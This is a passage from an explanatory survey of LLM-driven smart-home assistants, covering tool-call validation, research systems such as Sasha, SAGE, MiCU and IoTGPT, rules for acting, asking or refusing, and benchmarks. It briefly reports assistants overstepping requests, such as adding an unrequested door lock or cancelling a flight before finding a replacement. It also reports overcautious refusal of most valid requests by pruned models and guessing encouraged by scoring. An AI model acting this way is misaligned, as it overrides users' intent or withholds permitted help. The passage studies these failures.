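Midea tested the trained model in its working assistant for a month, on millions of user requests. The share of tasks completed rose by 1.34%. Guo and colleagues also report fewer memory-related errors but give no figure. One would expect a small overall gain, since most requests don't involve a stored preference.

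Midea's design limits the buildup of outdated preferences by saving only what a user explicitly asks it to remember and excluding requests that matter only temporarily. Users can also ask it to delete a memory. But the design as described does not remove a preference that nobody mentions again, such as the grandparent's 24°C. An expiry date would help, and the assistant could also ask before applying a preference that is many months old. Either would be annoying when the preference is permanent.

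### The wrong day or the wrong place

A language model has no internal clock. If its prompt doesn't include the date, a model asked for the year gives one that is plausible from its training data, according to tianpan.co's *Temporal Context Injection* (2026). Some part of the system has to supply the time in the right time zone.

In *Assist can't get the date right*, a user with a recent OpenAI model found that at some point each evening the assistant began treating the next day as the current one. When asked on a Tuesday about tomorrow's weather, it gave Wednesday's forecast at noon but Thursday's at 10:30 pm. Yet it gave the correct date and time when asked for them directly. The user suspected that the model was also receiving the time in UTC, the international reference time, perhaps only when web search was on.

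The timing fits, because the user also asks about the Phillies and so may well live in the eastern United States, where 10:30 pm on a summer Tuesday is 2:30 am on Wednesday in UTC. The error would then occur from 8 pm to midnight local time each evening, so anyone who tested the assistant during the day would not see it.

Adding the correct date to the prompt did not help this user, perhaps because the model then had two dates to choose from. Other users recommended firmly instructing the model to call the time tool whenever a request depends on the date. Requests such as "in ten minutes" can avoid the problem, because the model can pass on the duration and let ordinary software count it, just as a lamp can add 20 points to its own brightness.

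Location information also goes out of date, especially for a person carrying a phone. One user in *Im experimenting with LLM and home assistant* built a check on whether it was safe to go outside. The model sometimes used the user's earlier location instead of checking the new one. It also confused rooms in the house with places outside, and tried to run the check for the living room. The user wanted the model to get the identity of the device making the request. Home Assistant now passes that identity directly to the tools, so a tool can look up the device's location without relying on the model's answer. This only helps if the recorded location is correct, and it was wrong for the speaker that was moved from the study to the bedroom.

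## Choosing the device, the function and the value

Even a model with accurate information about the home can write a faulty command. Early systems searched the model's reply for text that looked like a command. Most current ones ask the model for a tool call and check it against a schema, and some stop the model from writing anything that would fail the check. These methods work well against commands that software cannot read but do little about readable commands for the wrong device.

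### From reply to command

In a training example on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, the user asks to lock up the home office. The reply starts with the sentence "locking Home Office now", followed by a block that contains the action `lock.lock` and the device `lock.home_office`. A program that receives a reply like this has to extract the block and read it as JSON.

King, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sasha*, measured how often software had trouble reading models' replies. They asked several models for plans in JSON, and their software first tried to read the whole reply. If that failed, it tried only the part between the outermost curly brackets, in case the model had added a remark such as "Sure, here is the action plan". If that also failed, it tried to read that part as Python code, which looks similar. The software needed these fallbacks for 1% of GPT-4's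 replies and 43% of GPT-3.5's, but it could eventually read all of them. It needed them for 61% of the replies from a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and 38% of that model's replies were unreadable.

Software can check a tool call's function and arguments before running it. Home Assistant's older code returns an error if no tool has the name the model gave. The current version also validates the arguments against the tool's schema, according to its developer documentation. A schema can require an argument, limit a number to a range or list the allowed values. For example, Home Assistant's function for lights, `HassLightSet`, takes a brightness from 0 to 100.

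Restricted output applies the rules while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Software can rule out the tokens that would break the schema and rescale the rest:

new probability = old probability / total probability of the allowed tokens

This makes it impossible to write a stray word where the schema expects a bracket, or to leave out a required argument, an error that *SMH-Bench* still recorded in 2026. However, it can also hide a mistake. Suppose a user asks the assistant to turn off the balcony lamp, but the home has no balcony. The model gives the room "Balcony" a probability of 90%, "Bedroom" 6% and "Study" 4%. If the software allows only rooms with a lamp, "Bedroom" rises to 6 / (6 + 4) = 60% and "Study" to 40%. The lamp in one of those rooms goes off, although the user mentioned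 neither room. Without the restriction, the model would probably have written "Balcony", and the software could have replied that there is no such lamp. Designers can avoid this problem by including "no matching device" among the allowed values.

### One valid call and three faulty ones

The table shows four calls the model might write if someone in the example home says "turn off the desk lamp in the study".

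| Call | Fault | Can a schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `HassTurnOff {"name": "Desk lamp", "area": "Study"}` | None | There is nothing to catch |
| `HassTurnOff {"name": "Desk lamp", "area": "Study"` | The closing bracket is missing | Yes, because the software cannot even read the call |
| `HassTurnOff {"name": "Floor lamp", "area": "Study"}` | The study has no floor lamp | Yes, if the schema lists the devices in the home |
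| `HassTurnOff {"name": "Desk lamp", "area": "Bedroom"}` | It turns off the wrong lamp | No |

The condition in the third row matters because Home Assistant's documentation describes the argument `name` only as the name of a device or entity, with no list of permitted names. A call for the floor lamp would then have a valid form and fail only when the software looked for the lamp. Listing names and rooms separately isn't enough, because a call could still combine "Oven" with "Bedroom" when the bedroom has no oven. Giving each device a single identifier avoids this mismatch.

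No schema can catch the call for the bedroom lamp, because a schema describes valid calls and contains nothing about the person's request. Software could compare the two and detect that the request contains "study" but the call contains "bedroom". That would not help with "turn off the desk lamp", which names no room.

A call can also affect more devices than the user intended. All the arguments of `HassTurnOff` are optional, and the documentation lists a room alone as one possible combination. If the user says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the model gives the room but not the kind of device, the call covers everything in the kitchen, including the oven in the example home. In the forum thread *"off" triggers intent*, a user reports that the single word "off" produced a valid command that turned off all the lights. Another user blames a faulty sentence template for the language in use,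 so a language model may not have been involved.

### Function names that mislead

The model can choose the right device but the wrong function, especially if the function's name does not match what it does. For example, under a rule in Home Assistant's older prompt, `HassTurnOn` locks a door and `HassTurnOff` unlocks it. If the model swaps them, a request to lock the front door unlocks it, and no check of the call's format catches the error.

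The same two functions also control what Home Assistant calls covers, such as blinds and garage doors. Home Assistant's documentation says to use `HassTurnOn` to open a cover and `HassTurnOff` to close it. `HassTurnOn` therefore locks the front door but opens the garage door, so a model that infers the rule for covers from the rule for locks, or the reverse, will get it backwards.

Home Assistant uses clearer names in automations, which do not involve a language model, with separate actions called `lock.lock` and `lock.unlock`. Google's *Smart Home Lock Guide* also gives locks their own set of commands, LockUnlock. Errors are still possible with clear names. Home Assistant's *Open lock* explains that "open" releases the latch on locks that support it, so the door is ready to push, while "unlock" only unlocks it. Someone who says "open the front door" could want either.

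Owners may not be able to fix a badly named tool. According to a user in *Voice Assistant, Ollama, prompt*, tool descriptions cause most of the conflicts with owners' own instructions, and owners usually can't choose which built-in tools the model receives. Developers can now label a Home Assistant tool as "destructive" to help the model decide when to call it. But the label applies to the whole tool, so one that controls both lamps and locks can't be labeled destructive for the locks alone.

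### Sasha: reasoning in fixed stages

Two research systems from 2023, Sasha and SAGE, tried to improve the choice of device, function and value by breaking it into steps. Their scores are mainly of historical interest because the models they used are now several generations old.

King and colleagues built Sasha after studying what went wrong when a model was given everything in one prompt. They wrote 40 loosely worded commands, such as "make it cozy in here", and had GPT-4 plan a response to each in three simulated homes. Twenty people then rated the plans. The faults included missing a useful device, adding an unnecessary one, inventing one, and choosing a poor setting. The lowest-rated plans were those that used an unsuitable device when the home had no suitable one. For example, when told to "stop cleaning after sunset" in a home without a cleaning robot, GPT-4 sent a command to the smart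 speaker. In homes with suitable devices, the most common fault was adding an unnecessary one.

Sasha handles every request in the same order:

1. Clarifying: the model decides whether any device in the home is relevant. If not, Sasha says so and lets the person explain further.
2. Filtering: the model selects the relevant devices.
3. Planning: the model chooses their settings, or writes a rule for later.
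4. Execution: ordinary software sends the commands.
5. Feedback: the person can ask for changes.

With GPT-4, the share of commands that produced a plan when the home had no suitable device fell from 16% to 1%, while the share that Sasha wrongly declined rose from 0% to 4%. King and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 84% to 95%, but they count any plan as correct if the home contains a suitable device, even if the plan uses a different one. The relevance of the chosen devices, scored from −1 to 1, rose only from 0.63 to 0.64, so Sasha improved mainly at declining commands it could not carry out. The average response time rose from 9.5 to 14.8 seconds.

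Seven people then tried Sasha in a laboratory fitted out as a home. They gave 198 commands and needed about three for each goal. Many of the responses pleased them, but Sasha sometimes had difficulty choosing a value. When one participant asked for a "cooler tone" from the reading lamp, Sasha chose three colours in turn, all of them valid settings. The lamp turned deep blue, then deep red when she said that was too cool, then pink when she said that was a little too red.

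Sasha also ignored the current state of the devices. King and colleagues point out that if the model was set to give its most likely answer, "light it up a bit" would always produce the same brightness, however bright the room already was.

### SAGE: choosing tools step by step

*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop with no fixed order of steps. The model chooses a tool, software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses again until it decides that it has finished. In the paper's demonstration, someone says "Put on the game by the dresser". The model checks the person's stored preferences for a favourite team, finds nothing and asks the person. It then looks up the channel in the television schedule, works out which television is by the dresser, turns it on and changes the channel.

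The system identifies the television from photographs that the owner took during setup. A second model converts the person's description and each photograph into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the software measures how closely their directions match:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the vector for the description and b is the vector for a photograph. The software picks the device with the highest similarity. This lets a guest say "the light by the piano" without knowing the light's name. But some device always has the highest similarity, so the method as described picks one even if there is no piano.

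Rivkin and colleagues tested SAGE on 50 tasks in a simulated home with two televisions, four lights, a refrigerator and a dishwasher. With GPT-4, SAGE succeeded 75% of the time, while simpler systems reached about 30%. The comparison favoured SAGE because only SAGE had the preferences and photographs that some tasks required. One of the simpler systems was Sasha without its clarifying stage, which Rivkin and colleagues removed because it needed a person to answer. That stage had produced most of Sasha's improvement.

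Most of SAGE's failures with GPT-4 were on tasks that it completed on another attempt, so in a home the same request could work one evening and fail the next. Each task ran three times, for a total of 150 attempts, and a 75% success rate means that about 38 failed. Only nine of those failures came from tasks that failed all three times. In six of the nine, GPT-4 misunderstood a vague command. In the other three, it sent the command to the wrong part of a device, which could happen with a smart refrigerator that has separate controls for the fridge and freezer.

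Weaker models had more basic problems. In 35% of Claude 2.1's consistent failures, the reply was in the wrong format, and in 37% the model chose the wrong tool.

### MiCU: a small model trained for the job

Xiaomi's researchers trained a small model, MiCU, on home control instead of guiding a general one through more steps. MiCU has 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. In the test by Han and colleagues described earlier, MiCU got 94.61% of commands right, far more than DeepSeek-R1 or Xiaomi's old rules. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 74.60%.

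Han and colleagues discuss the command "set the bedroom desk lamp to Bright mode". The lamp has no such mode, and the person wants more light. A system that looks for a setting called "Bright" finds nothing, so the model has to work out that it should raise the brightness.

Of the 50,000 training examples, 30,000 were easy ones that software made by filling in sentence templates from the specifications of each kind of device, so the right answer was known in advance. The 20,000 hard ones were real commands from the logs of consenting users. People labelled nearly 1,000 commands by hand, and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the rest, using the ones most similar to each new command as a guide. It then reviewed its own answers, the system took a vote among several attempts, and people checked the results.

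Training started from Qwen3-4B, an open model. After some general training on Chinese text and long documents, the model learned from the easy examples and then the hard ones. Next, it learned to imitate about 25,000 explanations that DeepSeek-R1 had written with the correct answers in hand. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for readable output and for choosing the right device, action and value.

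Han and colleagues also tried other selections and orders of the examples.

| Training examples | Commands understood correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-4B, with examples in its prompt) | 34.11% |
| Easy only | 39.31% |
| Hard only | 92.78% |
| Easy and hard mixed | 93.01% |
| Hard first, then easy | 66.37% |
| Easy first, then hard | 94.61% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the hard examples. The easy ones added less than two points when they came first and lowered the score a lot when they came last. The explanations and reinforcement learning added little. Without them, the model trained on easy and then hard examples scored 93.68%. A company that wants to copy MiCU would probably gain most by collecting difficult real commands and labelling them well. The general-purpose models had only a few examples and some guidelines in their prompts, so the test is stronger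 evidence that training on Xiaomi's kind of data helps than that small models are better in general.

MiCU still sometimes chooses the wrong light. When the task was only to identify the device, it was right 96.80% of the time overall but 89.81% of the time for lights, because homes often have several similar ones. Han and colleagues examined 100 failed commands for lights. The most common cause was misjudging which device should take priority, and the least common was badly formatted output.

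### Compressing the device descriptions

MiCU's context averaged 353 tokens, and descriptions of the devices and their functions took up 94% of it. Han and colleagues therefore trained a second version, MiCU-fast, in which a single new token stands for everything a given kind of device can do. They first trained the model to produce the full description from the token and the token from the description, and then to answer questions about details, such as the range of brightness values. The prompt still contains each device's current state.

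MiCU-fast used 31.9% fewer tokens and handled 13.5% more requests per second. Its accuracy fell from 94.61% to 94.01%. It did no worse at choosing actions, perhaps because the long descriptions contained a lot of irrelevant detail. The disadvantage is that the meaning of each token is now stored in the model. If a manufacturer's update gives a lamp a new mode, someone presumably has to retrain the model before it can use that mode, whereas a written description only needs a new line.

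### Why corrections fell by 1.57% and accuracy rose by 32.05%

MiCU now handles all of the requests to the command-understanding feature in Xiaomi's app, which gets about 1.7 million page views a day. Han and colleagues summarise its effect with two figures that seem hard to reconcile: a 1.57% fall in user corrections and a 32.05% rise in audited accuracy. Both are differences in percentage points. The correction rate fell from 4.16% to 2.59% of requests. In the audit, where experts judged whether the chosen action matched what the person wanted, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 78.3%. (That is 31.2 points, not 32.05, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

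The figures differ mainly because they cover different requests. The correction rate includes all traffic, and most ordinary commands are probably so simple that the old rules already handled them. The experts looked only at complex sessions, 570 for each system, where the rules failed more than half the time. The correction rate also leaves out errors that nobody fixes.

A rough calculation shows that the figures are compatible. Suppose that MiCU improved only complex requests and that people corrected every error. The share of requests that are complex would then be

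1.57 / 31.2 ≈ 5%

If people corrected only half of the errors, the share would be about 10%. Han and colleagues do not give the real share, but either figure is believable. The results also look more alike as relative changes, with corrections down about 38% and errors in the audited sessions down about 59%.

Despite the 94.61%, MiCU still chose the wrong action for more than a fifth of the complex requests from real users in the audit.

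### IoTGPT: reusing solved subtasks

Sasha, SAGE and MiCU work out every request from scratch. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a system built for Samsung's SmartThings platform that saves its solutions and reuses them. IoTGPT splits "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into subtasks such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a light. For each subtask, it writes commands with blanks for the values, then fills in the blanks from the person's preferences. It stores the commands separately from the values, which it files under a keyword such as "sleeping", so a later request to keep the kitchen cool can reuse the air-conditioner commands with a different temperature.

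Before sending new commands to the real devices, IoTGPT runs them in a simulated copy of the home and has the model repair any that produce an error. This catches unsupported modes and malformed calls, but not a command for the wrong lamp, because that command runs without an error. In normal use, the user can also review the plan before it runs.

Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks with 26 simulated devices and the human review turned off. They also rebuilt Sasha and ran SAGE on the same models. With GPT-4o, Sasha completed 49.48% of the tasks. IoTGPT completed up to 83.51% on first use. When it repeated the tasks with new wording and a full memory, its success rate rose by as much as 18.31% in relative terms. The paper's main reported gain, up to 85.43% over earlier systems, is also relative and corresponds to a rise from 49.48% to about 92%. A task could count as a success even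 if the values didn't suit the person, such as a bedroom set to the wrong temperature.

With GPT-4o, a full memory reduced the average response time by 34% and the cost by 25% compared with first use. SAGE, which replans every request, took as long as 151 seconds for one instruction. Splitting requests into subtasks helped with reuse, because a reworded request may not match any stored request even when its parts do. On the reworded tasks, IoTGPT improved by 9.87%, while a version that stored only whole requests improved by 1.37%. Every task in the second round had already appeared in the first, so a household with more varied requests would probably benefit less.

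Newer models did not always score higher. IoTGPT's success rate fell with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to extra actions these models added. For example, when asked to save energy if nobody was home, IoTGPT also locked the door. Some people would welcome that, but the list of correct commands did not include it.

Fifteen people also tried the systems with GPT-4o. SAGE failed all of their medium and hard tasks because it immediately carried out requests that were supposed to wait for a trigger. One participant complained that it had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100, which is too loud for most living rooms but within the range that a schema would allow.

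Reusing a subtask can cause errors if the home has changed since IoTGPT stored it. IoTGPT checks whether the devices are still available and whether the keyword matches, but it infers the keyword only from the person's words. Suppose that in July it stored a subtask for "sleeping" that runs the air conditioner in cooling mode at 20°C. If the person makes the same request in January, the keyword will match and the air conditioner will still be available, so IoTGPT could reuse those settings and make a cold bedroom colder. Moving a lamp to another room could cause a similar error, because the lamp would still be available.

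Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the person's words don't fully describe the situation, and suggest adding information from sensors and cameras. But they warn that if IoTGPT divides situations too finely, few new requests will match a stored one, and it will have little to reuse.

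## When to act, ask or refuse

An assistant that chooses devices, functions and values well can still fail if it assumes that every request has exactly one correct command. In the example home, "turn off the desk lamp" has two possible commands and "turn on the balcony lamp" has none. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to act, ask or refuse.

### Vague requests and infeasible ones

An assistant can resolve a vague request by asking which of several reasonable readings the person meant, but a question doesn't help when the request is infeasible, meaning the home can't carry out any reading of it. If someone asks to turn on a balcony lamp that doesn't exist, the assistant should say there is no such lamp rather than ask which one they mean. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) distinguishes these cases in a set of 206 instructions for a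 home robot. "Go to the chair" is ambiguous when there are several chairs, while the robot should reject an instruction that names an absent object.

A missing device is the most obvious reason a request can't be carried out. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adds physical limits and timing conflicts. For example, someone might ask for 45°C from heating that only goes up to 30°C, or ask at five o'clock for a three-hour roast to be ready by six.

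Not every vague request needs a question. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each with a clear counterpart, sorted by whether the ambiguity concerns preference, common sense or safety. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reuses some of the preference tasks to test robots, but leaves out those where the choice is between interchangeable pieces of tableware and a sensible assistant would just pick one.

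Some requests only look infeasible. If speech recognition turned "bedroom lamp" into "balcony lamp", asking would help after all.

### Why assistants tend to act on both

The small models that Masood and colleagues tested acted on both kinds of request, as with the two lights and the missing air conditioner. One likely reason is that developers mostly train and test assistants on tasks that can be done. Suppose a test includes "turn off the desk lamp" and gives credit only for turning off the right lamp. A model that guesses between two lamps gets credit half the time, but it gets none if it asks, so training for a high score encourages guessing. Likewise, a model that has seen few refusals in training has learned mainly to write commands.

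The design around the model can also make infeasible requests harder to catch. The sorting prompt in *AdaHome* (2026) has the labels "direct", "indirect" and "ambiguous", but none for infeasible requests. The prompt includes the person's command but not the device list. If a home had no balcony lamp, "Turn on the balcony lamp" would still count as direct, and a later step would have to detect that the lamp does not exist.

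*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking. The model could complete one task in each pair. The other differed in a single detail, such as a missing tool, that made acting wrong. To get a pair right, the model had to do the first task and refuse or ask about the second, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at holding back. Some models recognised the problem too late. For example, they cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user.

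### The rule for acting

A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the assistant's reading of the request is right, H the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question. A right action costs nothing, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)H. The assistant should act when this is less than the cost of asking:

(1 − p)H < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/H

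Only the ratio of c to H matters, so c can be set to 1, and H is then how many times worse a mistake is than an unnecessary question. If turning off the wrong lamp is five times as bad, H is 5 and the assistant should act when it is more than 80% confident. If a mistake with the door lock has an H of 1,000, the assistant should be more than 99.9% confident before acting. If a mistake is no worse than a question, it should never ask.

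Suppose a home has two desk lamps, one of them in the study, and that turning off the wrong lamp has a penalty of 5 while asking has a penalty of 1. If someone in the kitchen says "turn off the desk lamp" and each lamp is equally likely, acting has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the assistant should ask. If the request comes from the study and the study lamp is 90% likely, the expected penalty of acting is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the assistant should act.

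The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The confidence is accurate, so that readings with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
- Every wrong action costs the same. If the possible mistakes differ, the assistant should multiply the probability of each by its cost and add up the results.
- The person always answers the question correctly.
- One of the readings is right, so refusing is never the best response.

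Derner drops the last assumption by giving a cost to each response in four situations.

| Response | Clear request | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties are based on preference, not measurement. For each response, software multiplies the penalty in each situation by that situation's estimated probability and adds the results, then picks the response with the lowest total. If the only doubt is whether a request is clear or infeasible, the robot acts when the probability of "clear" is above 2/3, refuses when it is below 1/4, and asks in between. If the request might be unsafe, the robot acts only when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 95%). If the request is either clear or ambiguous, the threshold for acting is 5/6 instead of the simple rule's 4/5, because a needed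 question carries no penalty here.

*CAPTURE* (2026), which is about attacks on the memory of personal assistants, proves a version of the rule that allows for wrong answers. If the person answers wrongly with probability ε and the assistant follows the answer, asking costs c + εH, and the rule becomes

p > 1 − c/H − ε

For the lock, a 2% chance of a wrong answer raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 21 and lowers the threshold for acting from 99.9% to 97.9%. Acting is no safer than before, but asking is less useful, which is one reason to protect a lock with more than a spoken "yes".

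### How accurate the model's confidence is

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. Derner did this ten times per instruction with small models from three families, each with and without a short reasoning step. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B called 199 of the household test instructions clear all ten times, but 38 of those were labelled unclear, though some of these labels may be debatable. The model was therefore right about 81% of the time when it consistently called an instruction clear. That is barely accurate enough to control a lamp, and far too low for a door lock.

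In two other settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were right, compared with 81% in the earlier setting. A correction based on one set of requests may therefore not suit another.

The correction can also stop an assistant from acting. After Derner adjusted Gemma's votes to fit household data, a unanimous vote of "clear" still left a probability of about 4% for each of the other three situations. Because acting on an unsafe request carries a penalty of 20, that 4% was enough to make Gemma ask a question every time, and it carried out none of the clear instructions in any of the tests.

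Derner's full method avoids this by combining the votes with the model's own ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the request is. It learned how to weigh them from 432 labelled instructions. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any model. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model simply chose between acting, asking and refusing. It also called the model eleven times per decision instead of once. Using the costs in the table, its average cost on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for the simple choice and 0.57 for stating the costs in the prompt, which took one call. Outside the household test, that single-call approach did about as well as the full method for most of the models that reasoned.

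These were decisions about text, and no robot moved, but they show how hard it is to establish that an assistant is reliable enough to control a lock. With no errors in 142 cases, the true error rate could still be about 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant is right at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 test requests without a mistake.

Separating uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action may also help. A model can have high confidence that its command for the study lamp is correct even when it is unclear which lamp the person meant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. The prompt instructs the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably had one in mind.

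### Testing models on impossible requests

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of infeasible requests in the home, is now mainly of historical interest. It contains 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 spoken-style instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote from machine commands. The invalid instructions refer to devices or functions that the home does not have. The prompt listed every device with its state and functions, and the model had to write commands or `error_input`. The model could not ask a question, so the test measures refusal but not clarification.

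Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The table gives success rates for each class of instruction, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Class | Test items | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 6,187 | 46.74% | 74.25% | 83.77% |
| One device, invalid | 6,765 | 79.07% | 87.10% | 88.36% |
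| Several devices, all valid | 245 | 13.88% | 45.71% | 57.51% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 97 | 0.00% | 61.86% | 64.04% |
| Several devices, mixed | 4,072 | 2.09% | 23.35% | 38.49% |
| All | 17,366 | 48.14% | 66.85% | 74.44% |

GPT-4o's success rate was 0.0% on the 97 multi-device requests in which every part was invalid. This does not mean that it tried to carry out all of them, because a model had to write `error_input` once for each invalid part to succeed, and the basic prompt did not mention this. When the prompt included examples that showed it, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 61.86%, or 60 requests.

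The other score that Li and colleagues report supports this explanation. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's outputs that are correct, with recall, the share of the required outputs that it produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a request has two invalid parts and the model writes only one error, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%, but the request still counts as a failure. The 97 requests had 2.3 parts on average, so a model that wrote one error for each request would have a success rate of 0% and an F1 of about 61%. GPT-4o's F1 without examples was 55.19%. It was therefore probably rejecting many of these requests in a way that would have been safe in a home.

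All-or-nothing scoring also lowers the results for long requests. If a request needs six actions and each has an independent 95% chance of success, all six succeed only

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. The mixed requests needed 6.21 outputs on average. o3-mini's F1 on them was 85.57%, and 0.8557 to the power of 6.21 is about 38%, very close to its actual success rate of 38.49%. F1 is not really the chance of getting each action right, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how a fairly good model can get such a low score. Whether the strict score is fair depends on the action that failed. Most people would forgive one light left on more readily than the oven.

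With the four examples, GPT-4o still wrongly rejected 805 valid single-device requests and wrote a command for 873 invalid ones, about 13% of each group, so its errors do not show a general tendency to act. In one case, it treated a light as unusable because the light was off. Another 668 valid requests failed because of formatting errors, such as quotation marks around a setting, which ordinary software could easily fix.

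Li and colleagues gave a Qwen model only the rooms that a search had picked out as relevant, but the search often missed the right room. The model got worse at valid requests and better at invalid ones, since it is easy to reject a request for a device that is not in the prompt.

Newer models do much better. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested five large models from 2026 on multi-device requests whose parts were either all valid or all invalid, though perhaps with different prompts. The models succeeded on 65% to 85% of the invalid requests and 54% to 75% of the valid ones. The small Qwen3.5-9B, before any extra training, succeeded on 63.89% of the invalid requests but only 10.91% of the valid ones.

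A model can do well on infeasible requests just by refusing almost everything. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's Alexa group tested the effects of removing parts of models to make them cheaper to run. Their small Qwen model wrongly refused 7.7% of the valid HomeBench requests before pruning and 80.8% after one method had removed half of the model. The pruned model also correctly refused 99.9% of the infeasible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only those.

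### The case against frequent questions

Asking the user a question takes time because the assistant has to speak it, wait for the answer, transcribe it and run the model again. That could easily take longer than switching a lamp back on after the assistant turns it off by mistake. Reasoning longer before acting also adds delay. In *SimuHome* (2025), models that reasoned before answering took three to five times as long as GPT-4.1.

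Questions also annoy users. If a household makes 50 clear requests a day and the assistant carries out 72% of them immediately, as Derner's cautious method did, the other 14 lead to an unnecessary question or refusal. If it carries out 92%, four do. The real difference would probably be smaller, because many of the clear instructions in that test closely resembled ambiguous or unsafe ones. Derner also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Google has treated Gemini's unnecessary questions as a fault to fix.

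People who hear many questions may start saying "yes" without listening, but there seems to be little research on how often this happens with voice assistants, or on how households respond to clarifying questions in general. Most tests use scripted replies or have a language model judge the question. Derner's scripted user confirmed unsafe instructions with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The full method still refused all of them, but a reduced version that made two calls per decision carried out one of them after the confirmation.

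The best reply to these objections is that the rule already limits questions to cases where they matter. An assistant that is 95% sure should turn off the lamp without asking, but it should ask before unlocking the door. People also have less reason to answer by habit if the assistant rarely asks.

The wording of the question matters too. "Do you mean the study lamp?" invites an automatic "yes", while "The study or the bedroom?" does not. *SMH-Bench* uses a language model to judge questions. It accepts a question about a missing device, action or scope, and rejects a generic one such as "What do you want to do?" It would probably also reject the question Derner's scripted robot asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?"

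The assistant should also ask about the detail that would resolve the most uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes choosing the question with the largest expected gain in information, and asking it only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. That question may not be about the detail with the most possible values. If someone says "make it nicer in here", the model has a hundred brightness levels to choose from, but asking "Warmer or brighter?" is more useful than asking for a brightness level.

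Sometimes the assistant can work out which device a person means without asking. Jung and colleagues tested models on 1,632 scenes with sound and pictures, in which people pointed at a device or referred to its noise, its position or their own room. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right device 95.3% of the time when the person named it and 97.6% when the clue was a sound, but only 76.4% for pointing and 72.4% for phrases like "my room", which depend on who is speaking. When four other models misread a gesture, they chose the device nearest to the person's hand or body about half the time. Using gestures also requires a camera in the room, and some households would rather answer a question than have one.

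## Carrying out commands and reporting the result

Once the assistant has decided to act, it has to send the command to the device and tell the person whether it worked. Most current assistants do both in a loop, where the model receives the result of one command before it writes the next one or speaks.

### The execution loop

Home Assistant's developer documentation includes sample code for this loop. For a request to set the living-room light to 60%, the steps are:

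1. Software sends the model the request, the prompt and the list of tools.
2. The model writes a tool call for the light with a brightness of 60.
3. Home Assistant checks the arguments against the tool's schema and runs the tool.
4. Software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model either writes another call, which takes the loop back to step 3, or writes a sentence for the speaker to say.

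The loop stops when the model has no new results to respond to, or after ten rounds. At 2 seconds per round, ten rounds take 20 seconds, so the limit mainly serves to prevent endless tool calls. The sample code has no special message for a request still unfinished after ten rounds, so a developer who copies it should add one.

If a tool fails, Home Assistant gives the model a result that names the error and flags the call as failed. The developer can also write the error message, for example "Calendar not found", which helps the model correct its next call. Older tools that return plain data without this flag will stop working in Home Assistant version 2027.11.

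An owner's script can also finish without returning anything. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* advises ending each script with a message that describes what it did, or what went wrong and how to recover. Otherwise the model may make up a reply or treat the missing message as a failure. But a fixed success message shows only that the script reached its last step. If the script ends with "The heating is on" and never checks the heating, the message has no more evidence behind it than the comment GPT-3 wrote in Marschalko's prototype.

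### Four meanings of "done"

When the speaker says "done", the person naturally assumes that the light has changed. The assistant may only have evidence of something earlier.

| Event | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Call accepted | Software has checked the call and agreed to run it | The hub or the manufacturer's server is offline |
| Command sent | The command has left for the lamp | The message gets lost, or someone has switched the lamp off at the wall |
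| Device acknowledged | The lamp has replied that it received the command | The bulb is broken, or the lamp is still fading |
| Physical state changed | The room is brighter | Someone turns the dimmer again |

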